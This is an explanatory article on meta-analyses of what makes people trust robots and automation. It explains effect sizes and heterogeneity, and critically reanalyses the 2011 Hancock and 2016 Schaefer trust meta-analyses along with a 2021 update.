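# Meta-analyses of what makes people trust robots, automation and AI

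## What a meta-analysis of trust measures and how it pools studies

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation examine why people hand a task to an autopilot, a robot or an AI adviser, and why they sometimes refuse to. A single experiment covers one machine, one task and one group of people, so since 2011 researchers have combined such studies in meta-analyses. They collect studies of the same question, convert the results to a common scale, and compute an average and an estimate of how much the results differ.

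Trust matters in practice because people can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call the first kind of mistake "misuse" and the second "disuse".

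### Trust, dependence and calibration

For Lee and See, trust is an attitude: a person's view that an agent will help them reach their goals under conditions of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine. The conditions matter because someone who can check every output, or who loses nothing when the machine errs, has little need to trust it. Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from research on attitudes, in which beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The most cited definition when they wrote, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, often once, after a session with the machine.

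Dependence is behaviour: using a machine or acting on its advice, whatever the person says about trusting it. For alerting systems there are two more specific terms. Reliance means accepting the system's silence as a sign that all is well, and compliance means acting on its alarms. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms because they describe observable acts and imply nothing about trust as the cause. (Lee and See, like many others, use "reliance" for dependence of every kind.)

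Trust is only one influence on how much people depend on automation. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience as other influences. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation between them across people was quite low. A meta-analysis of trust questionnaires is therefore weak evidence about what people will do with a machine.

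Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a machine's capability changes a lot but trust barely changes.

### Human, system and context factors

An antecedent is a factor that comes before trust and researchers think may raise or lower it. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) sorted antecedents into three groups. Human factors are features of the person, such as general propensity to trust. System factors are features of the machine, such as its failure rate. Context factors, which Hancock and colleagues call environmental, are features of the task and its setting, such as task complexity.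 They also split system factors into performance factors (reliability, false alarms, failures) and attribute factors (appearance, personality, how close the robot stands).

The researchers drew up this scheme from a literature review and expert advice before pooling any results, and some factors could have gone in other categories. For example, they count an operator's workload as a human factor but multitasking requirements as an environmental one, although handling several tasks at once is an obvious source of workload. Any average for "human factors" depends partly on choices like these.

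### Correlations, experimental differences and causes

Two kinds of effect size appear throughout this literature. The correlation r measures how closely a factor and trust vary together, on a scale from −1 to +1. For instance, survey respondents who rate a robot as more reliable may also report more trust in it. The standardised mean difference d is the difference between the means of two conditions divided by the standard deviation. If trust on a seven-point scale averages 5.0 among people who worked with a dependable robot and 4.4 among those who worked with a faulty one, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = 0.6/1.2 = .50. Some papers report g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) calls effects of this type "pairwise".

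The two scales do not line up number for number. Schulze (2004), in *Statistical Approaches to Meta-Analysis*, gives the usual conversion:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of .10 converts to a d of .20, an r of .30 to .63, and an r of .50 to 1.15. An r of .34 from surveys is therefore a stronger effect than a d of .60 from experiments, because it converts to a d of .72, but a reader comparing the unconverted numbers might conclude the opposite. Hancock and colleagues used separate thresholds for the two scales, calling an effect large if r was at least .40 or d was at least .80.

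Converting an effect size changes its units but not the design of the study behind it. In an experiment, the researcher decides, preferably at random, who gets the faulty robot. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in everything except the robot, so a difference in trust beyond chance must come from the robot's faults. A survey correlation doesn't establish the cause. Reliability may raise trust, but people who already trust a robot may also judge it more reliable, or a generally favourable attitude to technology may raise both ratings. Some d values also come from groups that the researcher did not assign, such as older and younger participants.

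Morris (2023) warns in *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research* that computing r or d "will not magically make studies comparable". A d is larger when the difference between groups is larger, but also when participants are more alike, because the standard deviation is smaller. A one-point difference in trust gives d = 1.0 in a sample with a standard deviation of 1, but d = 0.5 in a more varied sample with a standard deviation of 2. Studies that measure the same people twice raise a similar problem. Change scores often vary much less than raw scores, so dividing by their standard deviation can make the effect look larger than it is.

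### Pooling five invented studies

Suppose five imaginary studies of 100 people each correlate some factor with trust and find r = .10, .20, .30, .40 and .70. Each study here contributes one result, but a real paper can contribute several. Hancock and colleagues, for example, drew 69 correlations from 10 papers. Results from the same participants are not independent, so an analyst has to average them within each study or use a model that allows for the overlap.

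The steps below follow a procedure that John Hunter and Frank Schmidt developed for research on personnel selection, and they use formulas from Schulze. In the formulas, nᵢ is the number of people in study i, and k is the number of studies.

The pooled estimate is a mean weighted by sample size, r̄ = Σnᵢrᵢ / Σnᵢ. With samples of equal size, this is the ordinary average, 1.70/5 = .34.

The observed variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from that mean, Σnᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² / Σnᵢ. Here it is .0424, which gives a standard deviation of about .21.

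Some of that scatter would appear even if the true correlation were the same in every study, because each study drew a different 100 people. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about (1 − r̄²)² / (n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average sample size. That gives .782/99, or .0079.

Subtracting the sampling error variance (.0079) from the observed variance (.0424) leaves a residual variance of .0345, which estimates heterogeneity, the real variation between studies. Its square root, .19, is the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations. Sampling error explains about 19% of the observed variance.

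Under Hunter and Schmidt's rule of thumb, if sampling error accounts for at least 75% of the observed variance, the analyst treats the studies as estimating a single common effect. The threshold is below 100% because studies also differ in ways that analysts often cannot correct for, such as the reliability of their questionnaires, and Hunter and Schmidt presumed that these differences could account for the rest. By this rule the five studies are clearly heterogeneous, so the analyst should look for a moderator, a feature of the studies that changes the size of the effect. For example, the study with r = .70 may have used a different kind of machine.

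The rule has critics, and small samples can be noisy enough to hide real differences from it. If the same five correlations had come from studies of 20 people each, sampling error would account for about 97% of the observed variance. The studies would easily meet the rule, even though their results still range from .10 to .70. According to Morris, the Q test, a significance test for heterogeneity, also often misses true differences when the number of studies is low to moderate.

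Most recent meta-analyses report I² instead, which is the share of observed variance that reflects true differences between studies. When sampling error is the only artefact, I² is one minus the share above, or about 81% here. Software that computes it from Q would give a value a few points higher. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* points out that an I² of 90% is compatible both with effects that are all large and beneficial and with effects that range from beneficial to harmful. A high I² therefore doesn't show that effects vary widely, although readers often take it to. I² also depends on sample size. If the five studies had 1,000 people each, I² would rise from 81% to 98%, while the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations would rise only from .19 to .20.

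### Confidence, credibility and prediction intervals

The certainty of the mean of .34 depends on which sources of error the analyst counts. A common kind of fixed-effect analysis assumes that all the studies share one true effect, and counts only the error from sampling people. A random-effects analysis treats the studies as a sample of those that researchers might have run, and also counts the variation between studies.

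| Interval | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval, fixed-effect | .34 ± 1.96 × √(.0079/5) | .26 to .42 |
| 95% confidence interval, random-effects | .34 ± 1.96 × √(.0424/5) | .16 to .52 |
| 80% credibility interval | .34 ± 1.28 × √.0345 | .10 to .58 |

The fixed-effect interval is less than half as wide as the random-effects one, which is too narrow if the aim is to generalise beyond these five studies. Schmidt, Oh and Hayes (2009), in *Fixed- versus random-effects models in meta-analysis*, reanalysed 68 fixed-effect meta-analyses from five papers in *Psychological Bulletin*, most of them about differences between men and women. The published 95% intervals were on average 52% narrower than they should have been, making them effectively 56% intervals. By the same calculation, the invented interval of .26 to .42 is really a 60% interval. The narrower interval is appropriate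 for describing only the studies at hand, but few readers of a trust meta-analysis want that.

Random-effects models assume that studies are drawn at random from a population of possible studies, which, as Morris acknowledges, nobody does. They also estimate the variation between studies poorly when there are few studies, so he recommends the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which widens the interval when that estimate is unreliable. With five equal studies, the adjusted interval is the ordinary t interval for five numbers, here .05 to .63. The mean is still probably above zero, but its size is very uncertain. *Random effects meta‐analysis* tested how often such intervals contain the true value and found that the adjustment generally works well with few studies and high heterogeneity, unless the studies differ greatly in size.

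Unequal study sizes also affect the mean. If the study with r = .70 had 1,000 participants and the others kept their 100, weighting by sample size would raise the average from .34 to .57. Random-effects weights, 1/(between-study variance + sampling variance), would leave it near .35 if the between-study variance stayed at .0345. A very large study precisely estimates the correlation for its own robot and task, which may be unusual.

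A confidence interval concerns only the average effect. Predicting the factor's effect with another machine in another workplace requires the spread of true effects, which the 80% credibility interval estimates as .10 to .58, from hardly any effect to a large one. This interval understates the uncertainty because it treats the mean and variance as known. A prediction interval allows for uncertainty in both and is usually wider. Morris describes nine studies of a hiring test with a mean of .17, where the credibility interval ended at .31 but a comparable tolerance interval ran from −.03 to .46. In another example, with 37 studies and a mean of .27, the credibility interval was .12 to .42, but because the variance was uncertain, it could have been as narrow as .17 to .37 or as wide as .02 to .52.

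### What a large pooled effect leaves open

The factor with the largest pooled effect in a meta-analysis is not necessarily the one that matters most for trust in the world. Its effect may be large partly because of the contrasts that experimenters chose. Comparing a robot that fails on half its runs with one that never fails will probably produce a larger d than comparing 95% with 97% reliability, and neither contrast need resemble the differences between machines that people meet at work. Correlations depend on the available range in the same way. Among machines that all work almost perfectly, reliability hardly varies, so its correlation with trust will tend to be weak even if a failure would upset people greatly. The number of studies matters too. Hancock and colleagues found little effect of human factors in 2011, but warned that this might only reflect how few studies had examined them.

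More trust is not always better. If a friendlier voice raises trust by half a standard deviation and leaves the machine's error rate unchanged, users who had underrated the machine move closer to calibration, and users who already trusted it too much move further away. The pooled d is .50 either way. A researcher has to compare people's trust with the machine's actual capability to tell the cases apart. This applies even to reliability. A large positive effect of reliability is mildly reassuring because it means that trust responds to performance, but participants could trust the dependable robot more than the faulty one and still trust both too much.

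## The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots

Hancock and colleagues worked under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory. Soldiers' experience with robots had been mixed. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts. SWORD, a robot sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, was never used in the field because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly and soldiers did not trust it. Earlier reviews had discussed trust in robots without estimating how much any factor affected it.

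### Finding and choosing the studies

The researchers searched eight library databases, Army technical reports and Google Scholar for papers on robots and trust. They checked reference lists and asked experts from the military, industry and universities which papers were missing. Then they searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with 21 more specific terms, such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture".

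A study had to meet four criteria:

- Trust was a measured outcome of an experimental manipulation.
- The trust concerned a robot. Studies of trust in a software decision aid did not qualify.
- Participants watched or interacted with a robot, whether physical or simulated.
- The paper reported enough statistics to compute an effect size.

The search produced 29 empirical papers from 1996 to 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations, 11 supplied 47 experimental effects, and some supplied both.

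Two months later, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) published a longer version through the Army laboratory, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*. It describes the selection differently. They collected 168 articles and kept 19, and 29 is the number of empirical papers they excluded. More usefully, they list all 116 effects, so readers can compare the pooled figures with the individual effects. They do not give each study's sample size, so readers cannot reconstruct the exact weights from the list.

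### The published results

In this table, k is the number of studies, and positive values mean more trust. Hancock and colleagues gave no interval where they had only two studies.

| Factors | k | r | 95% interval | k | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | .26 | .21 to .31 | 11 | .71 | .53 to .89 |
| Robot | 8 | .24 | .16 to .31 | 8 | .67 | .48 to .85 |
| Robot: performance | 5 | .34 | .25 to .43 | 2 | .71 | – |
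| Robot: attributes | 5 | .03 | −.09 to .15 | 8 | .47 | .28 to .65 |
| Human | 7 | .09 | .00 to .19 | 2 | −.02 | – |
| Environment | 4 | .11 | .02 to .20 | 5 | .47 | .23 to .71 |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot, particularly its performance, matters most for trust. They called the environment's role moderate and found little evidence that human factors matter. They had also planned to split human factors into abilities and personal characteristics, and environmental factors into team and task, but had too few studies.

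According to the text, the correlational intervals for human and environmental factors both include zero, but in the table the human interval just touches zero and the environmental one starts at .02.

### Intervals that count only sampling error

The published intervals are too narrow for conclusions about robots in general. For the correlation between performance and trust, Hancock and colleagues report a sampling error variance of .01 across five studies. Their interval of .25 to .43 matches the calculation .34 ± 1.96 × √(.01/5). But they also report an observed variance of .43, of which sampling error accounts for only 3%. The interval therefore leaves out the differences between studies, which account for nearly all the variation.

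Using the observed variance in the same formula, as in the random-effects row of the invented example, gives .34 ± 1.96 × √(.43/5), or −.23 to .91. The next table shows the same recalculation for every row with a published variance.

| Factors | Recalculated interval for r | Recalculated interval for d |
|---|---|---|
| All | .03 to .49 | .41 to 1.01 |
| Robot | −.08 to .56 | .40 to .94 |
| Robot: performance | −.23 to .91 | two studies only |
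| Robot: attributes | −.22 to .28 | .12 to .82 |
| Human | −.19 to .37 | two studies only |
| Environment | −.22 to .44 | .07 to .87 |

Among the correlations, only the overall figure has an interval entirely above zero. More of the experimental effects do, although a t interval, which is safer with five studies, would extend below zero for the environmental effect (−.10 to 1.04). The experiments also give no good reason to rank performance above attributes, because the recalculated interval for attributes, .12 to .82, includes the performance estimate of .71.

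A variance of .43 is suspiciously large for five correlations. The study averages in the Army report have a variance of only about .21. Hancock and colleagues may have computed the .43 after applying Fisher's transformation, a standard step that moves large correlations further from zero. In that case the performance interval would be about −.22 to .73, which still includes zero.

### The two experiments on performance

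The experimental effect of performance comes from two studies, Ross (d = .71) and Tsui, Desai and Yanco (d = .74). Hancock and colleagues warned that two studies might not give a stable estimate, but were somewhat reassured that both effects were sizeable. The studies tested different things, however. According to the Army report, Tsui and colleagues varied how the robot behaved, and found that people trusted slow robots more than fast ones. A slow robot may seem safer to a bystander, but it isn't necessarily better at its task, so only Ross's study tested reliability.

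The main experiment in Ross's 2008 dissertation, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, which Hancock co-supervised, used data from 329 people. They watched two video feeds, supposedly from ground robots exploring an office building after a terrorist attack, and had to spot terrorists, civilians and bombs. Each feed came with a recommendation, such as "Terrorist Present", that they could accept or ignore. The recommendations were right either 75% or 95% of the time. Ross told some participants that the recommendations came from robots and others that they came from two students. The Army report does not show whether the meta-analysts left out trust in the "students".

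Ross picked 75% and 95% partly because an earlier experiment had shown that people trusted aids at those two levels differently. She needed a clear contrast for her main question, whether a poor aid damages trust in a good one working beside it. This was sensible for her purposes, but it limits d = .71 as an estimate of how much reliability matters, because she had chosen a gap that was already known to affect trust. An aid at 80% was not trusted significantly more than one at 75%.

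### Two performance studies without robots

The correlational estimate for performance looks like independent support. An r of .34 converts to a d of .72, almost the same as the experimental figure. But the five studies behind it disagree wildly. Averaging the correlations that Hancock and colleagues list for each study gives these figures:

| Study | Subject | Average r with trust |
|---|---|---|
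| Tenney and colleagues (1998) | Cockpit automation | .86 |
| Biros and colleagues (2004) | Deception detection with automation | .62 |
| Looije and colleagues (2010) | A robot health assistant | .20 |
| Ross (2008) | Aids for simulated ground robots | .03 |
| Kidd and Breazeal (2004) | Users' perception of a robot | −.44 |

The two largest correlations come from the two papers whose titles mention automation instead of robots. The paper by Tenney and colleagues is about pilots' opinions of cockpit automation. The other is by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, and an earlier thesis that appears to report the same experiment describes what participants did.

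Daly (2002) worked under Biros and Gunsch at the Air Force Institute of Technology on *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. He had 40 students and officer cadets direct simulated aircraft in a training program for crews of airborne command posts. The software recommended where to send the aircraft, and participants could accept its recommendations or steer by hand. Half of them read beforehand that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The second inclusion criterion was meant to exclude studies of software decision aids like this one. The Army report lists the Biros paper both among those excluded for dealing with trust in automation and among those included.

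Daly's measures also make a high correlation more likely. Participants answered seven questions on trust, three on predictability and one on dependability, all on the same questionnaire, and someone who generally liked the system would tend to give high marks throughout. The correlations show that people who found the software predictable also said they trusted it, but they don't show that better performance produces trust.

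Without the cockpit and command-software studies, three remain. Their simple average is −.07, and no weighted average of them can exceed .20, the highest of the three results. I don't read this as evidence that performance is unimportant to people who work with robots, because three studies that range from −.44 to .20 are not enough to tell whether it matters.

The claim that performance matters more also depends on the low correlation for attributes, .03, which is hard to reconcile with the list. The averages within the five attribute studies are .73, .31, .26, .12 and −.01, and the simple average of these is .28. The same method gives .25 for performance, so performance no longer ranks above attributes. If the other four studies counted equally, Ross's study, which averages −.01, would need about 90% of the total weight to bring the overall average down to .03, but its 329 participants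 are fewer than half of the 686 in the attributes row.

Ross's study may not belong in that row. Twelve of its correlations are labelled "anthropomorphism", which Hancock and colleagues treat as a feature of the robot. But Ross gave participants a questionnaire about their tendency to see human qualities in things, and correlated the scores with trust. If those are the twelve correlations, they involve a trait of the person and should count as human factors.

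### Human factors and the meaning of a minus sign

The experimental result for human factors, d = −.02, combines two studies. Kidd (2003) found no difference between men and women (.01). Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara (2005) found that older adults trusted robots less than young adults did, with three effects that average −.88. Combining .01 and −.88 gives −.02 only if the age study has about 3% of the weight. The two studies had 202 participants in total, so 3% would be about seven people, hardly enough to compare age groups. Equal weights would give −.44. Putting about 60% of the weight on the age study would give −.52, which differs from the printed figure by one digit, so −.02 could be a misprint. If so, the error appears throughout the text and tables of both versions.

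Even a correct average would be weak evidence of whether human factors matter. The minus sign on the age effect means only that older people trusted robots less. If the analysts had subtracted in the other direction, the effect would be +.88, which is large by their own threshold of .80. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. The human correlations range from −.52, for attitudes towards robots in one study, to .77, for personality traits in another, so their average of .09 is compatible with several human factors each mattering a good deal.

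The case that the environment matters more than the person would be weaker if nationality counted as a human factor. Hancock and colleagues count age and gender as human factors but culture as an environmental one. The largest environmental effect by far, d = 1.70, is the difference between Chinese and German participants in a study by Rau, Li and Li (2009). The simple average of the five environmental studies is .54, but it falls to .24 without the two that compare nationalities.

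### An overall effect larger than its parts

After the recalculation, the interval around the overall experimental effect of .71 runs from .41 to 1.01, which still excludes zero. Another problem is that .71 is higher than the figures for robot factors (.67), environmental factors (.47) and human factors (−.02), when an average normally lies between the averages of its parts.

Dropped minus signs may explain this. Averaging the listed effects within each of the 11 studies, and then across studies, gives .47. The averages are negative for two studies, the age study and one by de Ruyter and colleagues (2005) in which people put more trust in a robot with fewer social skills. Dropping those two minus signs raises the overall average to .71. Doing the same for robot factors alone raises that average from .56 to .67. Both results match the published figures to two decimal places, and the variances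 are close to the published ones. The match is striking, but it could be a coincidence, because Hancock and colleagues report weighting the studies by their precision and these averages are unweighted.

An average without signs can be a reasonable summary of how much the factors matter in either direction. But it cannot fall below zero, so it means little that its interval excludes zero. With the signs restored, the simple average of .47 has an interval of .04 to .90. Either average combines whatever factors researchers happened to test, from a robot's speed to its users' nationality, so a designer could not do much with it.

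### Presence and reliability

The safest findings concern particular factors. Three studies compared a robot in the same room with one that people saw remotely or on a screen, and in all three, participants trusted the robot in the room more. The effects were 1.13 and .93 in the first study, .37 in the second and 1.45 in the third. The simple average across studies is .95, which is larger than the published effect of performance, even though Hancock and colleagues class proximity as an attribute. But three studies are few, and the effects don't measure whether the extra trust was deserved.

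The experiment Ross used to choose her two reliability levels also gives some direct evidence that reliability affects trust. She randomly assigned 120 people to an aid that was right 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the time, without telling them the figure. Reported trust rose with reliability (r = .29, equivalent to a d of about .61). Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than Daly's questionnaire, but it comes from one simulated task lasting about 20 minutes.

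The broad claim that a robot's design affects how much people say they trust it therefore holds up, but the claims that performance matters more than attributes and that human factors matter little do not. Hancock and colleagues were more cautious about human factors than their main claim suggests, and called for experiments on training, workload, self-confidence and prior experience. They also had little evidence on false alarms, even though they give these as an example of a performance factor.

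The Army version includes a warning that is not in the journal article. Participants never had to make themselves vulnerable to a robot; researchers either asked whether they would trust it in a risky situation or watched what they did in a simulated one. Hancock and colleagues therefore considered the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the field.

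## The 2016 meta-analysis of trust in automation

Researchers began studying trust in machines in the 1980s, but little of their work dealt with robots. The 2011 criteria therefore excluded most of it, including studies of autopilots, alarms and software decision aids. Hancock and colleagues recognised that this "vast literature" could help explain trust in robots. Robots move around and often look like people or animals, so trust in them might work differently, but the researchers knew of few if any direct comparisons with trust in other automation.

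Members of the same group then pooled the automation studies and published the work twice, first as a 62-page Army Research Laboratory report in July 2014 and then as an article in the journal *Human Factors* in 2016. Both have the main title *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. The report has seven authors, and four of them, Kristin Schaefer, Jessie Chen, James Szalma and Peter Hancock, wrote the article. In the report, the researchers set out to compare trust in automation with their 2011 findings on robots. They reasoned that automation is a key dimension of any robot, so whatever affects trust in automation should matter for trust in robots too. In the article, they set out to expand the 2011 work to "all of automation interaction", because they expected people and machines to work together more closely in future.

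Comparing robots with automation requires separate samples, whereas an expanded meta-analysis combines them. If the 2016 article's averages include robot studies, the difference between them and the 2011 averages should not be treated as a difference between automation and robots.

However, the 2016 sample doesn't appear to be the 2011 sample with newer studies added, because it has fewer correlations (63 from 16 studies, compared with 69 from 10). The experimental evidence did grow, from 47 effects in 11 studies to 164 in 30. Schaefer and colleagues also had too few environmental effects to pool, although the 2011 analysis had averaged such effects. They may have left out some of the robot studies, moved some factors to another group, or required more studies before computing an average.

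### The published results

The article keeps the division into human, system and environmental factors, with automation in place of the robot. The added last column of this table converts each correlation to d with the formula from Schulze, so readers can compare it with the experimental effect.

| Factors | Experimental effect (g) | Correlation (r) | r converted to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .48 | .34 | .72 |
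| Human | .49 | .16 | .32 |
| Automation | .53 | .41 | .90 |
| Environment | too few | too few | – |

Schaefer and colleagues call both overall effects medium, but after conversion the correlation is one and a half times as large as the experimental effect. In 2011 the experimental effect was the larger of the two, at .71 compared with a converted correlation of .54. The fall in the experimental average from .71 to .48 may overstate the change, because the simple average of the 2011 experiments was .47 with the minus signs restored.

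The experimental average for all factors is .48, which is lower than both .49 and .53, so it can't be a simple blend of the human and automation effects. The environmental effects may have lowered it, if Schaefer and colleagues included them in the total. For example, if those effects had a tenth of the weight and the other two groups shared the rest equally, the environmental average would be about .21. Alternatively, some studies may have tested both human and automation factors. Such a study would count in both group averages but only once in the total, so a few with large effects could raise both group averages above the overall figure.

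The correlations are easier to reconcile. If they all involved either human or automation factors, the overall average of .34 implies that human factors had about 28% of the weight, equivalent to four or five of the 16 studies.

Schaefer and colleagues call the group averages "moderator effects", which could mislead readers who take the term to mean that the type of factor changes the size of the effect. It hardly does in the experiments, where the averages are .49 and .53, but in the correlations the averages differ by .58 after conversion.

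### Where the gap comes from

The converted figures suggest that the gap between automation factors and human factors is wider in the correlations than in the experiments mainly because the correlations for automation factors are unusually high. Automation factors rise from .53 in the experiments to .90 in the correlations, which accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the gap. Human factors fall from .49 to .32, which accounts for the rest.

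Correlations are likely to be high if many of them link two opinions about the same machine. In a survey, "reliability" is often the participant's own rating of how reliable the machine is. Participants who generally like the machine can rate both its reliability and their trust in it higher, as may have happened in Daly's study. In an experiment, the researcher changes the machine itself, and participants may not fully notice the change.

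The surveys and experiments needn't contradict each other. If ratings of a machine's reliability correlate .41 with trust, and its actual reliability correlates .62 with those ratings and affects trust only through them, then actual reliability will correlate .62 × .41 = .25 with trust. This converts to a d of .53, the published experimental effect for automation factors. I chose .62 to produce that match, but it isn't an extreme value. The calculation also assumes that the whole correlation of .41 is causal. If part of it comes from a general liking for the machine, actual reliability would have to correlate more strongly with the ratings to give the same result.

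This boost is smaller for human factors because a participant's age, gender and answers to a personality questionnaire aren't opinions about the machine. Analysts could test the explanation by separating correlations with perceived features of the machine from correlations with independently measured features. If the explanation is right, the second set should be much closer to the experimental results.

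### Traits with opposite signs

As in 2011, the low average for human factors may also hide stronger correlations of opposite sign. *Scared to Trust?*, a later study of highly automated driving, correlated four personality variables with trust:

| Variable | r with trust |
|---|---|
| Self-esteem | .37 |
| Self-efficacy (belief in one's own abilities) | .29 |
| Locus of control (beliefs about what controls events in one's life) | −.22 |
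| Depression | −.26 |

The two negative correlations were not statistically significant in this sample. The average of all four correlations is .05 with their signs, which looks like no effect, and .29 without them, well above the .16 that Schaefer and colleagues report for human factors. Scoring a questionnaire for absence of depression instead of depression could also change the pooled result, because it would turn −.26 into +.26 without any change in the participants.

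In experiments, the choice of which group's mean to subtract can push the average effect the other way. An analyst who always subtracts the lower mean from the higher one will get a positive average even if the factors have no consistent direction. For example, normally distributed effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of .61 would average .49 if their minus signs were removed.

The published average for the two human-factor experiments in the 2011 sample was −.02, but ignoring the signs gives an average of .44, close to the 2016 figure of .49. I wouldn't conclude from this that Schaefer and colleagues dropped the signs. Their sample was much larger, and they may have found human factors that raised trust consistently. Anyone with the individual effects could check by restoring each sign, stating which group comes first in each comparison, and averaging again.

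### The strength of the contrast

A wide contrast can inflate the experimental effect of a human factor, just as it can for reliability. Suppose a trait correlates .16 with trust across the whole population, and both have normal distributions. The expected difference in trust then depends on which people the researcher compares:

| Groups compared | Expected d |
|---|---|
| Above and below the median | .26 |
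| Highest and lowest quarter | .41 |
| Highest and lowest sixth | .48 |

The last figure is almost the same as the published experimental effect for human factors. So the same weak relationship could produce both the r of .16 and the g of .49, even if the surveys and experiments differed only in whom the researchers selected.

Researchers can also create the contrast themselves. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* describes a later experiment that compared angry, neutral and happy participants. One question asked whether they would feel a loss if they could no longer use the agent. The average answer was 1.29 in the angry group, 2.40 in the neutral group and 2.47 in the happy group. Happy and angry participants differed by about .98 standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes. Happy and neutral participants differed by only about .05, using the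 happy group's standard deviation. A meta-analyst could therefore record mood as a very large influence or a negligible one, depending on which pair they compared.

This example probably exaggerates the effect of mood on trust. It uses an item that produced a significant difference, and the item measures something closer to attachment than to an expectation that the agent will help. But the choice of pair would also matter with a better measure.

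To account for the size of the contrast between groups, an analyst would need to know how much the groups differed on the factor itself, for instance in years of age or hours of training. Experiments that test several levels of a factor, such as Ross's with six levels of reliability, help because they show how trust changes over the whole range. Mood and personality have no natural unit comparable to a percentage of correct recommendations, so comparing their effects on trust with that of reliability would still be partly arbitrary.

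### What counts as a human factor

The groups are broad enough that a few coding decisions can matter. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, which draws on Schaefer and colleagues among others, lists age, gender, personality, mood, fatigue, workload capacity and expertise among the human factors. The automation factors include the system's purpose, level of automation, accuracy, reliability and ease of use. Culture is listed as a human factor, but "cultural, and societal factors" are also listed under environment.

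The 2011 meta-analysis classed culture as an environmental factor, and culture had the largest effect in that group, 1.70. Adding a study with an effect that large to five human-factor studies that averaged .25 would raise their average to .49, if all six counted equally. If Schaefer and colleagues moved culture to the human group, they would have raised that group's average effect and left fewer environmental effects to pool. That could explain both changes since 2011, but so could a sample with more experiments on people and fewer on settings.

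Ease of use raises the same difficulty on the automation side. A system that an experienced operator finds easy may baffle a beginner, so a rating of ease depends on both the person and the machine. Regrouping the doubtful factors and averaging again would show whether the results depend on how the factors are coded. If the correlation for human factors stayed near .16 and the experimental effect near .49 under every reasonable grouping, coding could not explain the gap.

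### How much chance could explain

Sixteen studies are too few to rank two groups of factors if the results differ as much as they did in 2011. The recalculated intervals for the 2011 sample imply that correlations varied between studies with a standard deviation of about .38 for human factors and .46 for robot factors. If the human correlations in the 2016 analysis also had a standard deviation of .38, the 95% interval around their average of .16 would be −.17 to .49 with five studies. Even if all 16 studies had supplied human correlations, the interval would be −.03 to .35.

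Both intervals include .24, the correlation equivalent to the experimental effect of .49, so the drop for human factors could be due to chance. The higher correlation for automation factors, .41 against .16, is also uncertain. Even with 16 independent studies in each group, which is more than the whole sample could provide, the difference of .25 would have an interval of −.04 to .54, which includes zero. Studies that measured both kinds of factor in the same people might narrow this interval, and so would a sample with less variation than in 2011.

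The experiments also do not establish that human and automation factors have equal effects. Recalculating the published 2011 interval to allow for differences between studies gives a standard deviation of about .51 for experimental effects. If 30 independent studies had tested each group of factors, the difference of .04 would have an interval of −.22 to .30. Automation factors could have a clear advantage that the experiments did not detect, or human factors could have a smaller advantage.

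*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites the 2016 work as further confirmation that both automation and "human performance-related factors" are important. That phrase is too narrow, because the human group can also include age, personality and mood. If the positive sign reflects a consistent direction, the experimental average of .49 is a reason to drop the 2011 impression that human factors hardly matter. But an employer can't use it to decide whether to train operators, select them differently or change their workload, because it combines whatever human factors the experimenters happened to compare.

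## Later meta-analyses of trust in robots

In the decade after 2010, researchers ran many more experiments on trust in robots. These made it possible to check the 2011 meta-analysis's claims that a robot's performance affects trust most and that human factors affect it little.

### The 2021 update

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, extended the 2011 work with studies published since. They kept the three groups of factors, renamed the environmental group "contextual", and proposed a new model of the significant individual factors within each group.

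In the update, factors relating to the robot still affected trust more than factors relating to the person, according to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* (Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek, 2022). The main change was that several human factors became significant. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) lists personality, culture, comfort with robots and expertise, as well as two factors the update identified for the first time, performance expectancy and satisfaction with the interaction.

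A factor can become statistically significant as more studies are added, even if its average effect stays the same. In the 2011 meta-analysis, the average correlation for human factors was .09, and the published confidence interval just reached zero. With twice as many studies and the same average, the interval would have been about .02 to .16. The correlation would then have been statistically significant, but the effect would still have been small (r = .09, equivalent to d = .18).

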